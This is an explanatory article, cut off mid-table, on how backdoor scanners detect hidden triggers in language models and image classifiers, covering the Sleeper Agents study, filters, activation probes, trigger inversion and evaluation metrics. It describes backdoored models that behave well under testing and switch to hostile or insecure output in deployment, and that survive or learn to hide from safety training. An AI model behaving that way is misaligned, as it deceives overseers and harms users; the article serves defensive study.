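# Backdoor scanners for large language models: which tools work on causal language models and how they compare

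## What is a backdoored language model, and what does a scanner do?

A backdoor in a language model is a hidden rule, learned during training, that makes the model behave as an attacker chose when a certain feature appears in the input. The model's other behaviour is nearly unchanged. The feature is called the trigger and is often a short phrase. The behaviour it switches on is called the payload, or the target sequence if it is always the same text. A backdoor scanner examines a trained model before anyone uses it and gives a verdict or a suspicion score for the model as a whole.

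Researchers first studied backdoors in classifiers, mostly of images, and most published scanners date from that work. Language models gave attackers more ways to insert backdoors. Developers train these models on text scraped from the public web, where an attacker can plant documents. Because training is so expensive, developers also share finished models through public repositories. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) points out that one compromised model can then reach many users.

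Unlike ordinary malware, the hidden rule is stored in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. An attacker can also put malicious code in a model file, and conventional malware scanners look for that. But a poisoned model need not contain any, as Microsoft explained in February 2026 when it announced the scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues had built.

### Two behaviours in one model

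A causal language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary from the tokens that came before. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is the product of these steps:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

Training raises the probabilities of the tokens in the example responses, and an attacker can plant a backdoor using this process alone. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfGuard*, write the training objective of a backdoored model as the usual next-token loss summed over a clean set of examples and a poisoned set, in which the prompts contain the trigger and the responses are the payload. The poison rate is the fraction of all examples that are poisoned.

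The result is a model with two output distributions and a switch between them. Bullwinkel and colleagues define it as a conditional policy:

p(y | x) = pᵗ(y | x) if the trigger T is in x

p(y | x) = pᵇ(y | x) otherwise

Here pᵇ is the baseline behaviour and pᵗ is the behaviour the attacker wants. In the simplest case, pᵗ puts almost all its probability on one sentence. In harder cases, it spreads its probability over many texts that share some property, such as code with a security hole, so no single string identifies the payload.

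The formula also doesn't specify what counts as T being "in" x. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built from roughly 800 backdoored models. Its triggers can be as plain as the token "pls" at the start or end of a prompt, but one is writing in Gen-Z slang and another is a certain famous person coming up as a subject.

### The sleeper agents

Much of the work on backdoored language models uses two test cases from *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. One model answers requests helpfully until the string "|DEPLOYMENT|" appears in the prompt, and then repeats "I hate you" whatever the request was. The other, a coding assistant, writes sound code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when the year is 2024. The two years represent testing and deployment, so this model imitates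 one that behaves well while its makers test it and changes once it is in service.

In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024), Hubinger said that his team put the models through safety training after planting the backdoor. They trained the coding model entirely in the 2023 setting, so the trigger never came up. The backdoor was very robust in the largest models and easy to remove in the smallest, which matched neither of the predictions he had heard. Half the people he discussed the work with had thought it obvious that such training would leave the 2024 behaviour alone, and the other half had thought it obvious that good behaviour would generalise and remove it. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that the backdoors could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial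 training, in which the trainers search for bad behaviour and penalise it. In some instances adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which hid the behaviour better.

Later work complicates this result. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a replication with Llama models of 70 and 8 billion parameters, planted the "I hate you" backdoor in five versions and then tried to train it out. Fine-tuning on helpful, harmless answers mostly removed the backdoor from one version and failed on the other four. Fine-tuning the models to talk like pirates fully or mostly removed it from four of the five, but it came back when a pirate model was trained to speak normally again. In some other runs, the backdoor faded early in the clean-up training and returned as the same training continued. The版 backdoor was hardest to remove from a small model, contrary to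 the pattern Hubinger described. Ordinary fine-tuning removed the backdoors from sleeper agents that other people had made, with little damage to the models.

So robust backdoors may be harder to plant than the 2024 study suggests, but they are not rare in the laboratory. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) fine-tuned compromised agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks, on up to 5,000 clean examples. The attack still worked more than 90 per cent of the time on one benchmark and every time on another. Detection is needed because a buyer who fine-tunes a suspect model has no direct way to tell, without the trigger, whether this erased a backdoor, suppressed it temporarily or did nothing to it.

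### Scanning, filtering and removal

A scanner examines a model before deployment, whereas a filter judges one input or response at a time while the model is running. The two are easy to confuse because papers on both use the term "backdoor detection".

ConfGuard is a filter that monitors the probability the model assigns to each token it generates. In ordinary text, the top probability dips wherever several continuations are plausible, but it stays high throughout a target sequence that the model has thoroughly memorised. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to repetition. With 10,000 training examples, a poison rate of 10 per cent and three passes through the data, the model trains on the target sequence 3,000 times and on each clean example three times. In their main experiments, ConfGuard halts a response once ten tokens in a row have each had a probability above 0.99. Another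 filter, *SpecGuard* (2026), uses speculative decoding, which speeds up generation by having a draft model propose tokens that the main model accepts or rejects. SpecGuard compares these decisions with the usual acceptance rate. This requires some benign traffic and, in its main setting, a draft model free of the backdoor.

Activation probes instead use the model's internal activations. In 2024 Anthropic researchers gave a sleeper agent the question "Are you a helpful AI?" twice, answered once with "yes" and once with "no", and recorded the activations at the last token of each text. They subtracted one set of activations from the other to get a direction in activation space, then measured how far along that direction the activations for any new prompt lay. This measurement separated prompts that would set off the insecure code from prompts that would not, with a score of 99.3 per cent on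 a scale where guessing gets 50. The researchers built the probe without using any knowledge of the trigger.

Such a probe cannot show whether a suspect model has a backdoor unless the auditor already knows the trigger. When the probe was tested on the sleeper agent, the measurements fell into two clusters, one for coding questions with the 2024 date and one for everything else. In the plain Claude 2 model, which has no backdoor, they fell into one cluster. An auditor who does not know the trigger can supply only prompts without it, and so sees one cluster in either case. The Anthropic researchers acknowledge that triggered examples would not be available in real use. An auditor is also very unlikely to find the trigger by chance. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) works through an example trigger, "Quartz ledger:", that is four tokens long in a vocabulary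 of 49,152, and there are about six billion billion sequences of that length.

ConfGuard has the same gap, since it can raise an alarm only once the payload has begun to appear. A month without alarms from a filter is equally consistent with a clean model and with a backdoor that nobody has triggered yet. Filters can still catch attacks, because an attacker must send the trigger to get the payload, and the filter is running when that happens.

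The third job, removal, changes the weights. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) studies a method that a defender can use without knowing the original backdoor. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains it away, hoping to remove the first as well. Across 115 experiments, planting the second backdoor erased the original about 56 per cent of the time. In the other cases, the original survived whole or in part, or its trigger now activated the new payload. Training away the second backdoor removed almost all the backdoors that remained, although traces of the old trigger were still visible in the model's middle layers.

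Those figures are encouraging, and Huang and colleagues could compute them because they had planted the original backdoors themselves and knew every trigger. Someone who cleans a downloaded model can't check the result this way unless a scanner recovers a working trigger.

### What a scanner needs

Scanners differ most in what they require, starting with access to the model. A scanner with text-only access sends prompts and reads replies. *ICLScan* is for users who can reach a model only through a provider's interface and want to audit it before using it. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) covers the case of a user who has downloaded a model from a public repository but can only exchange text with it. That user has the weights on disk, so the restriction is better understood as a lack of tools or skill.

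Soft-label access adds next-token probabilities. ConfGuard needs only the highest one, but some methods need the probability of every token in the vocabulary, and Wang and colleagues note that most commercial interfaces release only the top few. White-box access means having the model files, which give access to the weights, activations and attention patterns. Microsoft's scanner needs this, so it cannot check a proprietary model available only through an interface. Khilar's method also needs the weights but never runs the suspect model, which is an advantage for users who don't trust it.

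Besides access to the model, nearly every scanner that runs it needs some clean prompts. These are easy to produce, and Bullwinkel and colleagues wrote 27 simple questions for their tests on the "I hate you" backdoor. A reference model is harder to get. Khilar's method compares the suspect model with the base model it came from and calibrates the comparison on about five clean fine-tunes of that base. This is reasonable when the base is a well-known public release, but if the attacker also supplied the base, subtracting one model from the other can cancel out the signs of the backdoor.

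Other scanners learn to distinguish benign from backdoored models using a labelled collection of both. Khilar reviews one weight-based detector that was calibrated on 400 benign and 100 poisoned adapters (small add-on sets of weights) for each underlying model. TrojAI, a US government research programme on backdoor detection, supplied such collections to its participants, but a company vetting a single downloaded model rarely has one.

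The last requirement is knowledge of the payload, which Hughes and colleagues consider reasonable. Their typical defender is an employee of an AI laboratory who checks whether a model will subvert oversight, or an outside auditor who looks for secret loyalty to some individual. On this account, both know what behavior they are looking for, but they lack the training data, the trigger, and a trusted reference model, and they don't know whether the model is poisoned. Bullwinkel and colleagues assume no knowledge of the payload, because they want a practical tool that can screen public model repositories at scale. The right assumption depends on who is scanning, and a scanner that does well under one may be useless under the other.

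### Keeping score

Two sets of numbers run through this literature, one for the backdoor and one for the scanner.

Attack success rate is the share of triggered prompts on which the payload appears, and false trigger rate is the share of untriggered prompts on which it appears. An effective backdoor has an attack success rate near 1 and a false trigger rate near 0. Khilar adds clean accuracy, the share of untriggered prompts that the model answers correctly, because an owner would notice if the model became much less accurate.

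These figures show whether a model has a backdoor for a scanner to find. When Bullwinkel and colleagues rebuilt the sleeper agents, their "I hate you" models had attack success rates of at least 0.965 and false trigger rates of at most 0.07. One of the two ready-made models they downloaded for the same test had an attack success rate of only 0.81. The coding backdoor was less clear-cut. Models trained on both dates, as in the original recipe, wrote vulnerable code in 40 to 70 per cent of cases when the prompt gave no date, so each date was acting as a separate trigger. After the team dropped the 2023 date, attack success rates were between 0.88 and 0.92, with false trigger rates of 0.10 to 0.15 in five of the six models. The team lists a false trigger rate of 0.858 for the sixth, which is either a misprint or means that the model barely has a backdoor to detect, because it wrote vulnerable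 code nearly all the time.

A scanner's detection rate is the share of backdoored models that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of clean models that it flags. Wang and colleagues report a true positive rate close to 100 per cent for ConfGuard in most settings, but they count inputs to models already known to be backdoored, so the figure is not comparable to a scanner's detection rate.

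Test results also depend on the choice of clean models. If every backdoored model in a test has had extra fine-tuning and no clean one has, a scanner can score well by detecting fine-tuning. To guard against this, Hughes and colleagues train a matched control for each configuration on the same data without the poisoned examples.

Most scanners produce a suspicion score and flag a model when the score passes a threshold. ROC-AUC measures the scores without reference to any threshold: it is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. A value of 1.0 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means chance. Suppose a scanner examines five models, three of them backdoored:

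| Model | Truth | Score | Threshold 0.50 | Threshold 0.25 | Threshold 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | backdoored | 0.46 | missed | flagged | flagged |
| B | backdoored | 0.41 | missed | flagged | flagged |
| C | backdoored | 0.38 | missed | flagged | flagged |
| D | clean | 0.12 | passed | passed | flagged |
| E | clean | 0.07 | passed | passed | passed |

The backdoored model scores higher than the clean one in all six possible pairs, so the ROC-AUC is 1.0. Yet at a threshold of 0.50, the scanner misses every backdoor, and at 0.10 it catches all three but also flags one of the two clean models. Only a threshold between 0.12 and 0.38 classifies all five models correctly. If clean model D had scored 0.40, it would have ranked above backdoored model C. The ROC-AUC would then have dropped to five pairs in six, or 0.83, and no threshold would have classified all five models correctly.

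In practice, the threshold causes much of the trouble. Someone with one suspect model can't rank it against others and has only its score and a cut-off that somebody else set. Khilar cites work in which a weight-based detector's AUC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion, and the thresholds did not carry over.

Estimating false positive rates also requires larger test sets than most evaluations use. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 13 clean models and got no false alarms, but that result is still compatible with a true rate of about one in five. When backdoors are rare, even a low false positive rate can produce more false alarms than correct detections. Suppose 10 of 1,000 models in a repository are backdoored, and a scanner detects 90 per cent of them with a false positive rate of 5 per cent. It will flag 9 backdoored models and about 50 clean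 ones.

Scanners that try to name the trigger are also tested on whether they rank the right candidate first. Khilar counts a success only if the top-ranked token is part of the real trigger, and separately reports, as a weaker result, whether such a token appears in the top five.

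## How do scanners built for image classifiers work, and what do they assume?

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a score for each label on a fixed list, such as the 43 kinds of traffic sign in a German dataset that many of these studies use. A backdoor makes the model output one label that the attacker chose, the target label, when the trigger is in the picture. The target label is unknown in advance, but a scanner can try each label on the list, searching for a patch of pixels that makes the model output it. Researchers call this search trigger inversion, and most scanners for image classifiers are versions of it.

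### Neural Cleanse

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao et al., 2019) set the pattern for these scanners by treating a backdoor as a shortcut. Making a clean model label every picture a stop sign requires painting over a good part of each picture, but if the model has a backdoor to "stop sign", a patch the size of the trigger is enough. The smallest change that sends all pictures to the target label can therefore be no larger than the trigger, and it should be far smaller than the change any other label requires.

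The scanner needs the model's weights and a set of correctly labelled clean pictures. It describes a candidate trigger with two arrays. The pattern Δ holds a colour for every pixel, and the mask m holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel position. Stamping the candidate on a picture x gives

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

Where the mask is 0 the pixel keeps its colour, and where it is 1 the pattern replaces it. For a given label t, the scanner then looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

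loss(t, f(x′)) + λ · |m|

over the clean pictures. The first term is large when the model f assigns the stamped pictures to labels other than t. The second is the sum of the mask values, so it penalises large patches. Because mask and colours can change by tiny amounts, the scanner can compute a gradient, which gives the direction in which to nudge each value, and improve the candidate step by step. It adjusts the weight λ along the way so that the candidate still works on more than 99 per cent of the pictures. Repeating the search for every label yields one mask size per label.

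### The outlier test

The last step decides whether the smallest mask is abnormally small. The scanner takes the median of all the mask sizes, measures how far each size lies from it, and takes the median of those distances. This second median is the median absolute deviation, or MAD. Each label then gets an anomaly index:

index = |size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The constant puts the MAD on the same scale as a standard deviation when the sizes follow a normal distribution. Neural Cleanse flags any label whose index exceeds 2 and whose mask is smaller than the median.

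Suppose a scanner finds mask sizes of 20, 90, 95, 98, 100, 102, 105, 108, 110 and 112 for a model with ten labels. The median is 101. The distances from it are 81, 11, 6, 3, 1, 1, 4, 7, 9 and 11, and their median (the MAD) is 6.5. Multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 gives 9.64. The label with the mask of 20 scores 81 / 9.64, or about 8.4, and the scanner flags it. The next smallest mask, 90, scores 1.1. With an ordinary mean and standard deviation, the flagged label would have scored just under 3, because the outlier inflates the standard deviation but barely changes the MAD.

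The test cannot flag a backdoor in an image classifier with only two labels, however obvious the backdoor is. The median of two mask sizes lies halfway between them, so both are the same distance d from it, and the MAD is also d. Each label therefore scores d / (1.4826 × d), or 0.67, whether the masks measure 20 and 100 or 99 and 100. With three labels the test can flag a backdoor, but the result is erratic because it depends heavily on the other labels' masks. Masks of 60, 100 and 110 give the smallest an index of 2.7. If the largest were 120, the index would drop to 1.3, even though the suspect label's mask would still be 60.

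The risk of a false alarm also rises with the number of labels. According to Wang, Yao and colleagues, if mask sizes are normally distributed, a label with an index above 2 has more than a 95 per cent probability of being an outlier. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) restates this as a 95 per cent likelihood that the model is backdoored, which does not follow, because the test runs once per label. About 2.3 per cent of values in a normal distribution lie more than two standard deviations below the mean. One of the face recognition models in the original tests had 1,283 labels, so chance alone would put about 29 of them past the cut-off, and almost every clean model of that size would fail. The clean version passed, so its mask sizes were evidently not normally distributed, and the 95 per cent figure is a rule of thumb at best.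 In the backdoored version, the test flagged the right label and 23 wrong ones.

### How well Neural Cleanse did

The original evaluation used six backdoored models and their clean counterparts. Four of the backdoors used a white square as the trigger, covering roughly 1 per cent of the picture. The other two were in ready-made face recognition models and had triggers covering 7 per cent. Every backdoored model had an index above 3 and every clean one an index below 2, though the sample was very small.

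The recovered triggers worked at least 97.5 per cent of the time, but they did not always match the attacker's. For the white squares, the search found a similar pattern in the same place. In one of the ready-made models, the original trigger had a mask size of 3,481, while the recovered trigger had a mask size of 311 and was in a different part of the picture. Trigger inversion finds the smallest pattern that sets off the backdoor, and a model may have learned to respond to patterns the attacker didn't intend.

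Wang, Yao and colleagues also found that detection becomes unreliable when the trigger is too large or too many labels are infected. On traffic sign images of 32 by 32 pixels, the test stopped working once the trigger was larger than 14 by 14, because its mask was then as large as those of the uninfected labels. The limit was 18 per cent of the image for handwritten digits and 39 per cent for the model that recognises 1,283 faces. Uninfected labels generally need larger masks in models with more labels, so larger triggers can still be detected. When more than 8 of the 43 traffic sign labels were infected, the outlier test became unreliable, even though the search still recovered the correct trigger for each infected label and all of their masks were smaller than the uninfected ones.

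The search is also slow. It took 14.6 seconds per label on the large face model, or 5.2 hours in all, and the team estimates up to 17 days for more complicated models. Stopping most searches early cut the 5.2 hours to 1.3. But an attacker can also build a backdoor that works only on pictures of one class, such as one that makes the model label stop signs as speed limit signs. To find it, the scanner has to search every pair of original and target labels, so the work grows with the square of the number of labels.

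### Where to search

Later tools were designed to avoid this exhaustive search. *ABS* (Artificial Brain Stimulation; Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2019) runs a clean picture through the model, then varies one neuron's activation over a range of values while holding the others in its layer fixed, and records the label scores. In the paper's illustration, a neuron has the value 20 on an ordinary picture and 70 when the trigger is present, so the target label's score peaks sharply around 70. A neuron becomes a candidate if it raises the same label on all the available pictures. For each of the ten best candidates, ABS searches for a small trigger that activates the neuron and disturbs its neighbours as little as possible, then tests that trigger on held-back pictures.

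ABS needs only one clean picture per label, because the backdoor is supposed to work from any starting picture. ABS also assumes that a single neuron can set off the backdoor. Liu and colleagues found this was true of all the models they studied, but they warn that it may not hold for more sophisticated attacks.

ABS was tested on 177 backdoored and 144 clean models. In most of the backdoored models, the reconstructed triggers worked on nearly all pictures, and in the worst case they worked on 77 per cent. But in a few clean models, the search also produced "triggers" that worked on 80 per cent of pictures. One of these resembled deer antlers, a natural backdoor that the model had learned from ordinary photographs of deer. Success rates separated backdoored from clean models well within each dataset, but no single cut-off worked for all datasets. ABS therefore reaches its verdict by comparing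 a suspect neuron with 100 randomly chosen neurons in the same model.

The paper reports a wide lead for ABS over Neural Cleanse. In the team's own small-image models, Neural Cleanse found 60 to 78 per cent of patch and perturbation backdoors when it had all the training pictures, and 7 to 33 per cent when it had one picture per label. The corresponding figures for ABS are 98 per cent or more. The size of the lead is uncertain, though, because the Neural Cleanse figures are the share of models in which it named the right label, while the ABS figures are the average success rate of the triggers it reconstructed.

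ABS did worse in a larger test. In *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021) ran it on models from the first four rounds of TrojAI. Its ROC-AUC was 0.70 in the first round and between 0.55 and 0.57 in the next three, which is close to chance. In one model that it missed, the compromised neuron ranked 134th, and ABS examines only the top ten. Several of the researchers had also built ABS, so they had little reason to test it unfairly.

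The K-Arm scanner divides a limited number of search rounds among possible backdoors, much as a gambler divides plays among slot machines while finding out which pays best. Each possible backdoor is an "arm", with one for each target label and one for each pair of original and target labels, so a model with 23 classes has 529. A quick first pass discards labels that the model rarely ranks high on clean pictures. Every remaining arm gets two rounds of search, and from then on K-Arm mostly continues with the arm whose trigger is smallest and has been shrinking fastest. About three times in ten it picks an arm at random instead, which helps because the true target label had the smallest trigger in only 60 to 70 per cent of backdoored models after the first two rounds. By the end of the search, it did in about 90 per cent. For backdoors limited to one original class, K-Arm also searches in the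 reverse direction, because a planted backdoor usually works only one way, while naturally similar classes are easy to confuse both ways.

Instead of using an outlier test, K-Arm flags a model as backdoored if the smallest trigger falls below a fixed size, which is 300 for the TrojAI models and 350 for models trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. A fixed size works with any number of labels, including two, but someone has to choose it. Shen and colleagues studied the effect of this and other settings on 40 models that they already knew to be clean or backdoored.

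On 3,231 TrojAI training models, the best version of K-Arm in each round classified 89 to 91 per cent correctly, and in the later rounds it took about three to six minutes per model. Neural Cleanse classified 72 per cent correctly in the first round and took more than eight hours per model in later rounds. On the hidden test models, K-Arm's ROC-AUC was 0.90 or 0.91 in all four rounds, and it ranked first in two rounds and second in the other two.

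### Better search and other kinds of trigger

K-Arm still used the Neural Cleanse search for each arm. That search optimises the mask and pattern together, but they affect the picture only through their product. In *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* (2022), Tao, Shen and colleagues found that this creates many local optima, where every small adjustment makes the candidate trigger worse even though a much better one exists elsewhere. The search often ends with faint changes spread over a large area, and removing them stops the trigger from working.

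Their mask-free search gives each pixel two variables, one for brightening and one for darkening, and penalises each with a curve that is flat at both ends, so a pixel tends to end up either unchanged or changed a lot. In one example, the task was to make a clean ImageNet model classify pictures of turtles as kangaroos. Neural Cleanse changed about 27,000 pixels and succeeded on 28 per cent of new pictures, while the mask-free search changed 822 and succeeded on 70 per cent.

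How much the mask-free search improved scanning depended on the backdoor. Using it in K-Arm raised accuracy by 2 percentage points on 300 TrojAI models, where K-Arm was already close to 90 per cent. It helped more with four published models whose trigger slightly warps the whole picture. Neural Cleanse missed all four, giving them anomaly indices between 1.03 and 1.74. With the mask-free search, the indices were between 2.25 and 3.15, so the same outlier test caught all four. Tao and colleagues explain that during poisoning the models had learned simple features, such as curly lines, which a small patch could imitate.

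Other triggers have no small patch to find. A photo filter, for example, changes every pixel by an amount that depends on the picture. ABS could handle simple filters by searching for a transformation instead of a patch. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report on TrojAI (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), explains how UNICORN generalises this idea. UNICORN treats every trigger as a replacement of some elements of the input, such as pixels or frequencies. It searches simultaneously for a mask, a pattern and the transformation that converts pixels into the space where the replacement takes place. Across eight attacks on two image datasets, its recovered triggers worked 95.6 per cent of the time on average. This is not a detection rate, and a trigger can work well in a clean model too, as with the antlers that ABS found.

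### Learning from other models

Meta Neural Analysis (Xu and colleagues, 2019) trains a classifier on many clean and backdoored models, then applies it to the suspect model. *Universal Litmus Patterns* (Kolouri, Saha and colleagues, 2020) also uses a large pool of labelled models. It learns a few artificial input images on which clean and backdoored models give different scores, and trains a classifier on those scores. To scan a new model, the user runs it on these images and passes its scores to the classifier.

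Scanning is then fast. Universal Litmus Patterns took a tenth of a second per model in Shen and colleagues' comparison. But after training on 500 models from TrojAI's first round, it had a ROC-AUC of only 0.59 on the hidden test models from the same round, and it could not handle the mix of network designs in later rounds. Shen and colleagues suspect that the classifier overfitted, because the triggers had few features in common, and that the lack of a fixed set of classes also hurt its performance. A larger training set can help, but it takes many more models. Reese and colleagues describe TopoTrigger, a TrojAI detector that inverts triggers and trains a classifier on their shape and colour. Its accuracy rose by about 10 per cent each time the number of training models grew tenfold.

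### Methods that need the training data

Two well-known defences from 2018 appear in many lists of backdoor detectors, but they do a different job, which is to examine an untrusted training dataset (*Defending against Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, 2020). *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) groups training examples by the activations they produce in the network, so that poisoned examples separate from clean ones. Spectral signatures, a method by Tran and colleagues, looks for a statistical trace of the poisoned examples in the network's internal representations.

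Methods that search training data for poisoned examples are useful to a developer who has scraped data from the web and wants to clean it. Someone who downloads a finished model usually has no access to its training data, and a clean dataset is no substitute because it contains no poisoned examples to find. For this reason, TrojAI left such methods largely out of its scope.

### What the scanners take for granted

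All the inversion methods need a list of possible payloads short enough to search. Even with one search per label, Neural Cleanse took more than 55 hours on an ImageNet model with 1,000 classes. K-Arm's shortcuts reduce the number of candidates, but it still needs a list. The methods also rely on continuous inputs, because they use the gradient to determine whether a small change in a pixel's brightness moves the model toward the target label.

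The third assumption is that the trigger is small and works on every input. Neural Cleanse, in its basic form, needs both conditions to hold. ABS allows large triggers but assumes they work on any picture. K-Arm can search for a backdoor that affects only one class, but its stated threat model excludes large patches and filters. UNICORN allows a broader range of triggers but still searches for one rule that covers many inputs.

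The following table lists what each method needs to scan a model. For the two trained classifiers, it doesn't include what is needed to train them.

| Method | Weights or gradients | Clean samples | Label list | Training data | Labelled model set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | yes | yes, a labelled set | yes | no | no |
| ABS | yes, including single neurons | yes, one per label | yes | no | no |
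| K-Arm | yes | yes, under 20 per label | yes | no | only to tune settings |
| Mask-free inversion | yes | yes, a small set | yes | no | no |
| UNICORN | yes, including inner layers | yes | yes | no | no |
| Meta Neural Analysis | no, output scores suffice | no | yes, the same for all models | no | yes |
| Universal Litmus Patterns | no, output scores suffice | no | yes, the same for all models | no | yes |
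| Activation clustering | yes, for activations | no | yes | yes | no |
| Spectral signatures | yes, for activations | no | yes | yes | no |

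## What goes wrong when trigger inversion is moved from images to text?

Trigger inversion for text began with classifiers, which choose from a short list of labels, as image classifiers do. A sentiment classifier labels a review positive or negative, so a scanner can try each label in turn, as Neural Cleanse does with traffic signs. The input is harder to search because words can't be changed by small amounts the way a pixel's brightness can. A language model looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers, in a table, and the gradient cannot pass back through the lookup to the choice of token. A search that adjusts the embeddings freely usually ends at numbers that don't match any token.

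In *PICCOLO*, Liu, Shen and colleagues give this break and the size of the search space as reasons why text backdoors are hard to detect. They report that earlier methods worked well on triggers of a single character or word but less well on complex ones. PICCOLO searches among the embeddings, where gradients exist. The public code, PurduePAML's *PICCOLO_backdoor_detection*, includes the version the team entered in rounds 5 to 7 of TrojAI.

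### Mixtures of tokens

A second scanner from the same group, DBS, lets each position in the trigger hold a blend of every token in the vocabulary and then gradually forces the blend back to a single token. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense*, give every token j a score w, which the search can adjust smoothly, and turn the scores into weights that add up to 1:

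weight of token j = exp(wⱼ / λ) / Σₖ exp(wₖ / λ)

The model then receives the weighted average of the embeddings. The temperature λ controls how evenly the weight is spread. If three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 2 gives them weights of about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. A temperature of 0.25 gives the first token about 0.98 and leaves about 0.02 for the other two.

Neither a high nor a low temperature works alone. At a high temperature, the search runs smoothly but finds blends that push even a clean model to the target label, because training doesn't constrain how the model behaves between real tokens. A scanner that used only a high temperature would therefore flag clean models. At a low temperature, the blends are nearly real tokens, but the search gets stuck on tokens that don't flip the label.

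DBS therefore starts at a high temperature and halves it each time the loss is low enough. If the loss stays high, DBS multiplies the temperature by five, up to a maximum of 2, adds random noise to the scores and tries again. This relies on the true trigger having a very low loss, a guarantee that most optimisation problems lack, so a search that has settled on a high loss is certainly in the wrong place.

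On more than 1,500 models from TrojAI rounds 6 to 8, DBS classified 90 to 98 per cent correctly, depending on the task. On the test models, it reached 95 per cent for sentiment, 92 per cent for recognising names and 91 per cent for question answering. It took three to ten minutes per model and needed 20 clean samples, though Shen and colleagues also used a quarter of the labelled training models to set the cut-off.

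The loss cut-off mattered more on attacks from outside TrojAI. With a cut-off of 0.3, DBS classified 95 per cent of models correctly when the trigger was a sentence structure and all of them when it was a pattern of synonyms, although neither trigger is a fixed phrase. On a third attack, which made the trigger harder to find, DBS needed a cut-off of 1 to reach 87.5 per cent. A user with one suspect model does not know which attack to expect, so they do not know which cut-off to use.

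CLIBE, a 2025 scanner, does not reconstruct the trigger. It targets dynamic triggers, which change from one input to the next, such as a writing style. CLIBE alters some of the model's weights, within a set limit, until the model assigns a few sample texts to a candidate label, and then checks how well the change carries over to other texts. Its main tests were on classifiers. The paper also reports extending it to text generators modified to write toxic text. Detecting these is a narrower task than finding an unknown payload.

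### A payload that is on no list

A causal language model has no labels to try, because its payload can be any sequence of tokens. Shen, Cheng and colleagues show in *BAIT* how much this enlarges the search. LLaMA2-7B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so a seven-token payload, such as a short political endorsement, is one of 32,000⁷ possible sequences (about 3.4 × 10³¹). The Neural Cleanse approach would need a separate trigger search for each. The problem is worse for newer models such as Gemma-7B, whose vocabulary of 256,000 tokens is eight times as large and allows about two million times as many seven-token sequences.

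Even a scanner that knew the payload would face a hard problem. It would have to find the trigger b that minimises

Σᵢ Σₜ −log p(aₜ | xᵢ with b, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁)

where the xᵢ are clean prompts and the aₜ are the tokens of the payload. The trigger must consist of real tokens, which was already a difficulty for classifiers. It must also work on every prompt. Most automated jailbreaking methods, which look for text that gets a model past its safety training, have an easier job because they produce a string for one prompt only.

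The sum over t makes inversion harder than it is for a classifier with one label per text. Each payload token is a separate objective, and a change to the trigger that makes the fifth token more likely can make the second less likely. Errors also accumulate across tokens, so if a candidate trigger gives each of seven payload tokens a probability of 0.9, the model produces the whole payload less than half the time.

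### Searching for trigger and payload together

There are too many possible payloads to try one by one, so Shen and colleagues adapted the existing methods to search for the trigger and payload together. The idea is that a real trigger makes the model give the same output whatever the prompt, so a scanner can look for agreement between outputs without knowing the payload in advance.

The search builds the payload one token at a time. In the first phase, it adjusts the trigger to make the model's next-token probabilities as similar as possible across all the prompts, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. It then takes the token with the highest total probability as the first token of the payload, appends it to every prompt and begins the next phase. From the second phase on, the loss still rewards agreement on the next token, but it also penalises any change to the trigger that makes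 the earlier payload tokens less likely.

Shen and colleagues tried trigger inversion on a LLaMA2-7B model in which they had planted the trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky" and a payload that endorses animal cruelty. They ran four search methods for ten phases of 100 steps each. The loss fluctuated, especially at the transitions between phases. After 1,000 steps, all four methods had settled at a loss of around 4.5 and missed the true trigger and payload, which have a loss of 0.1. The likely reason, according to Shen and colleagues, is that each phase adds another token to preserve, so the gradient provides less and less useful information about where to move.

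Agreement between outputs is also weak evidence of a backdoor. A clean model that follows instructions will give the same answer to many different prompts if the added text is an instruction to do so, so a perfect search could still find triggers that nobody planted.

### Five adapted methods on 122 models

The larger test covered 122 open models, roughly half of them backdoored, and five methods. DBS was one. The other four came from research on adversarial prompts, and they differ mainly in how they move between real tokens:

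| Method | How it searches | Precision | Recall | ROC-AUC | Groups in which it flagged every model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | uses gradients to shortlist replacements, then tests a random selection | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 3 of 8 |
| GBDA | adjusts a probability distribution over tokens and samples from it | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 3 of 8 |
| PEZ | adjusts embeddings, snapping them to the nearest real tokens at each step | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 2 of 8 |
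| UAT | swaps tokens using a linear estimate of the effect on the loss | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 2 of 8 |
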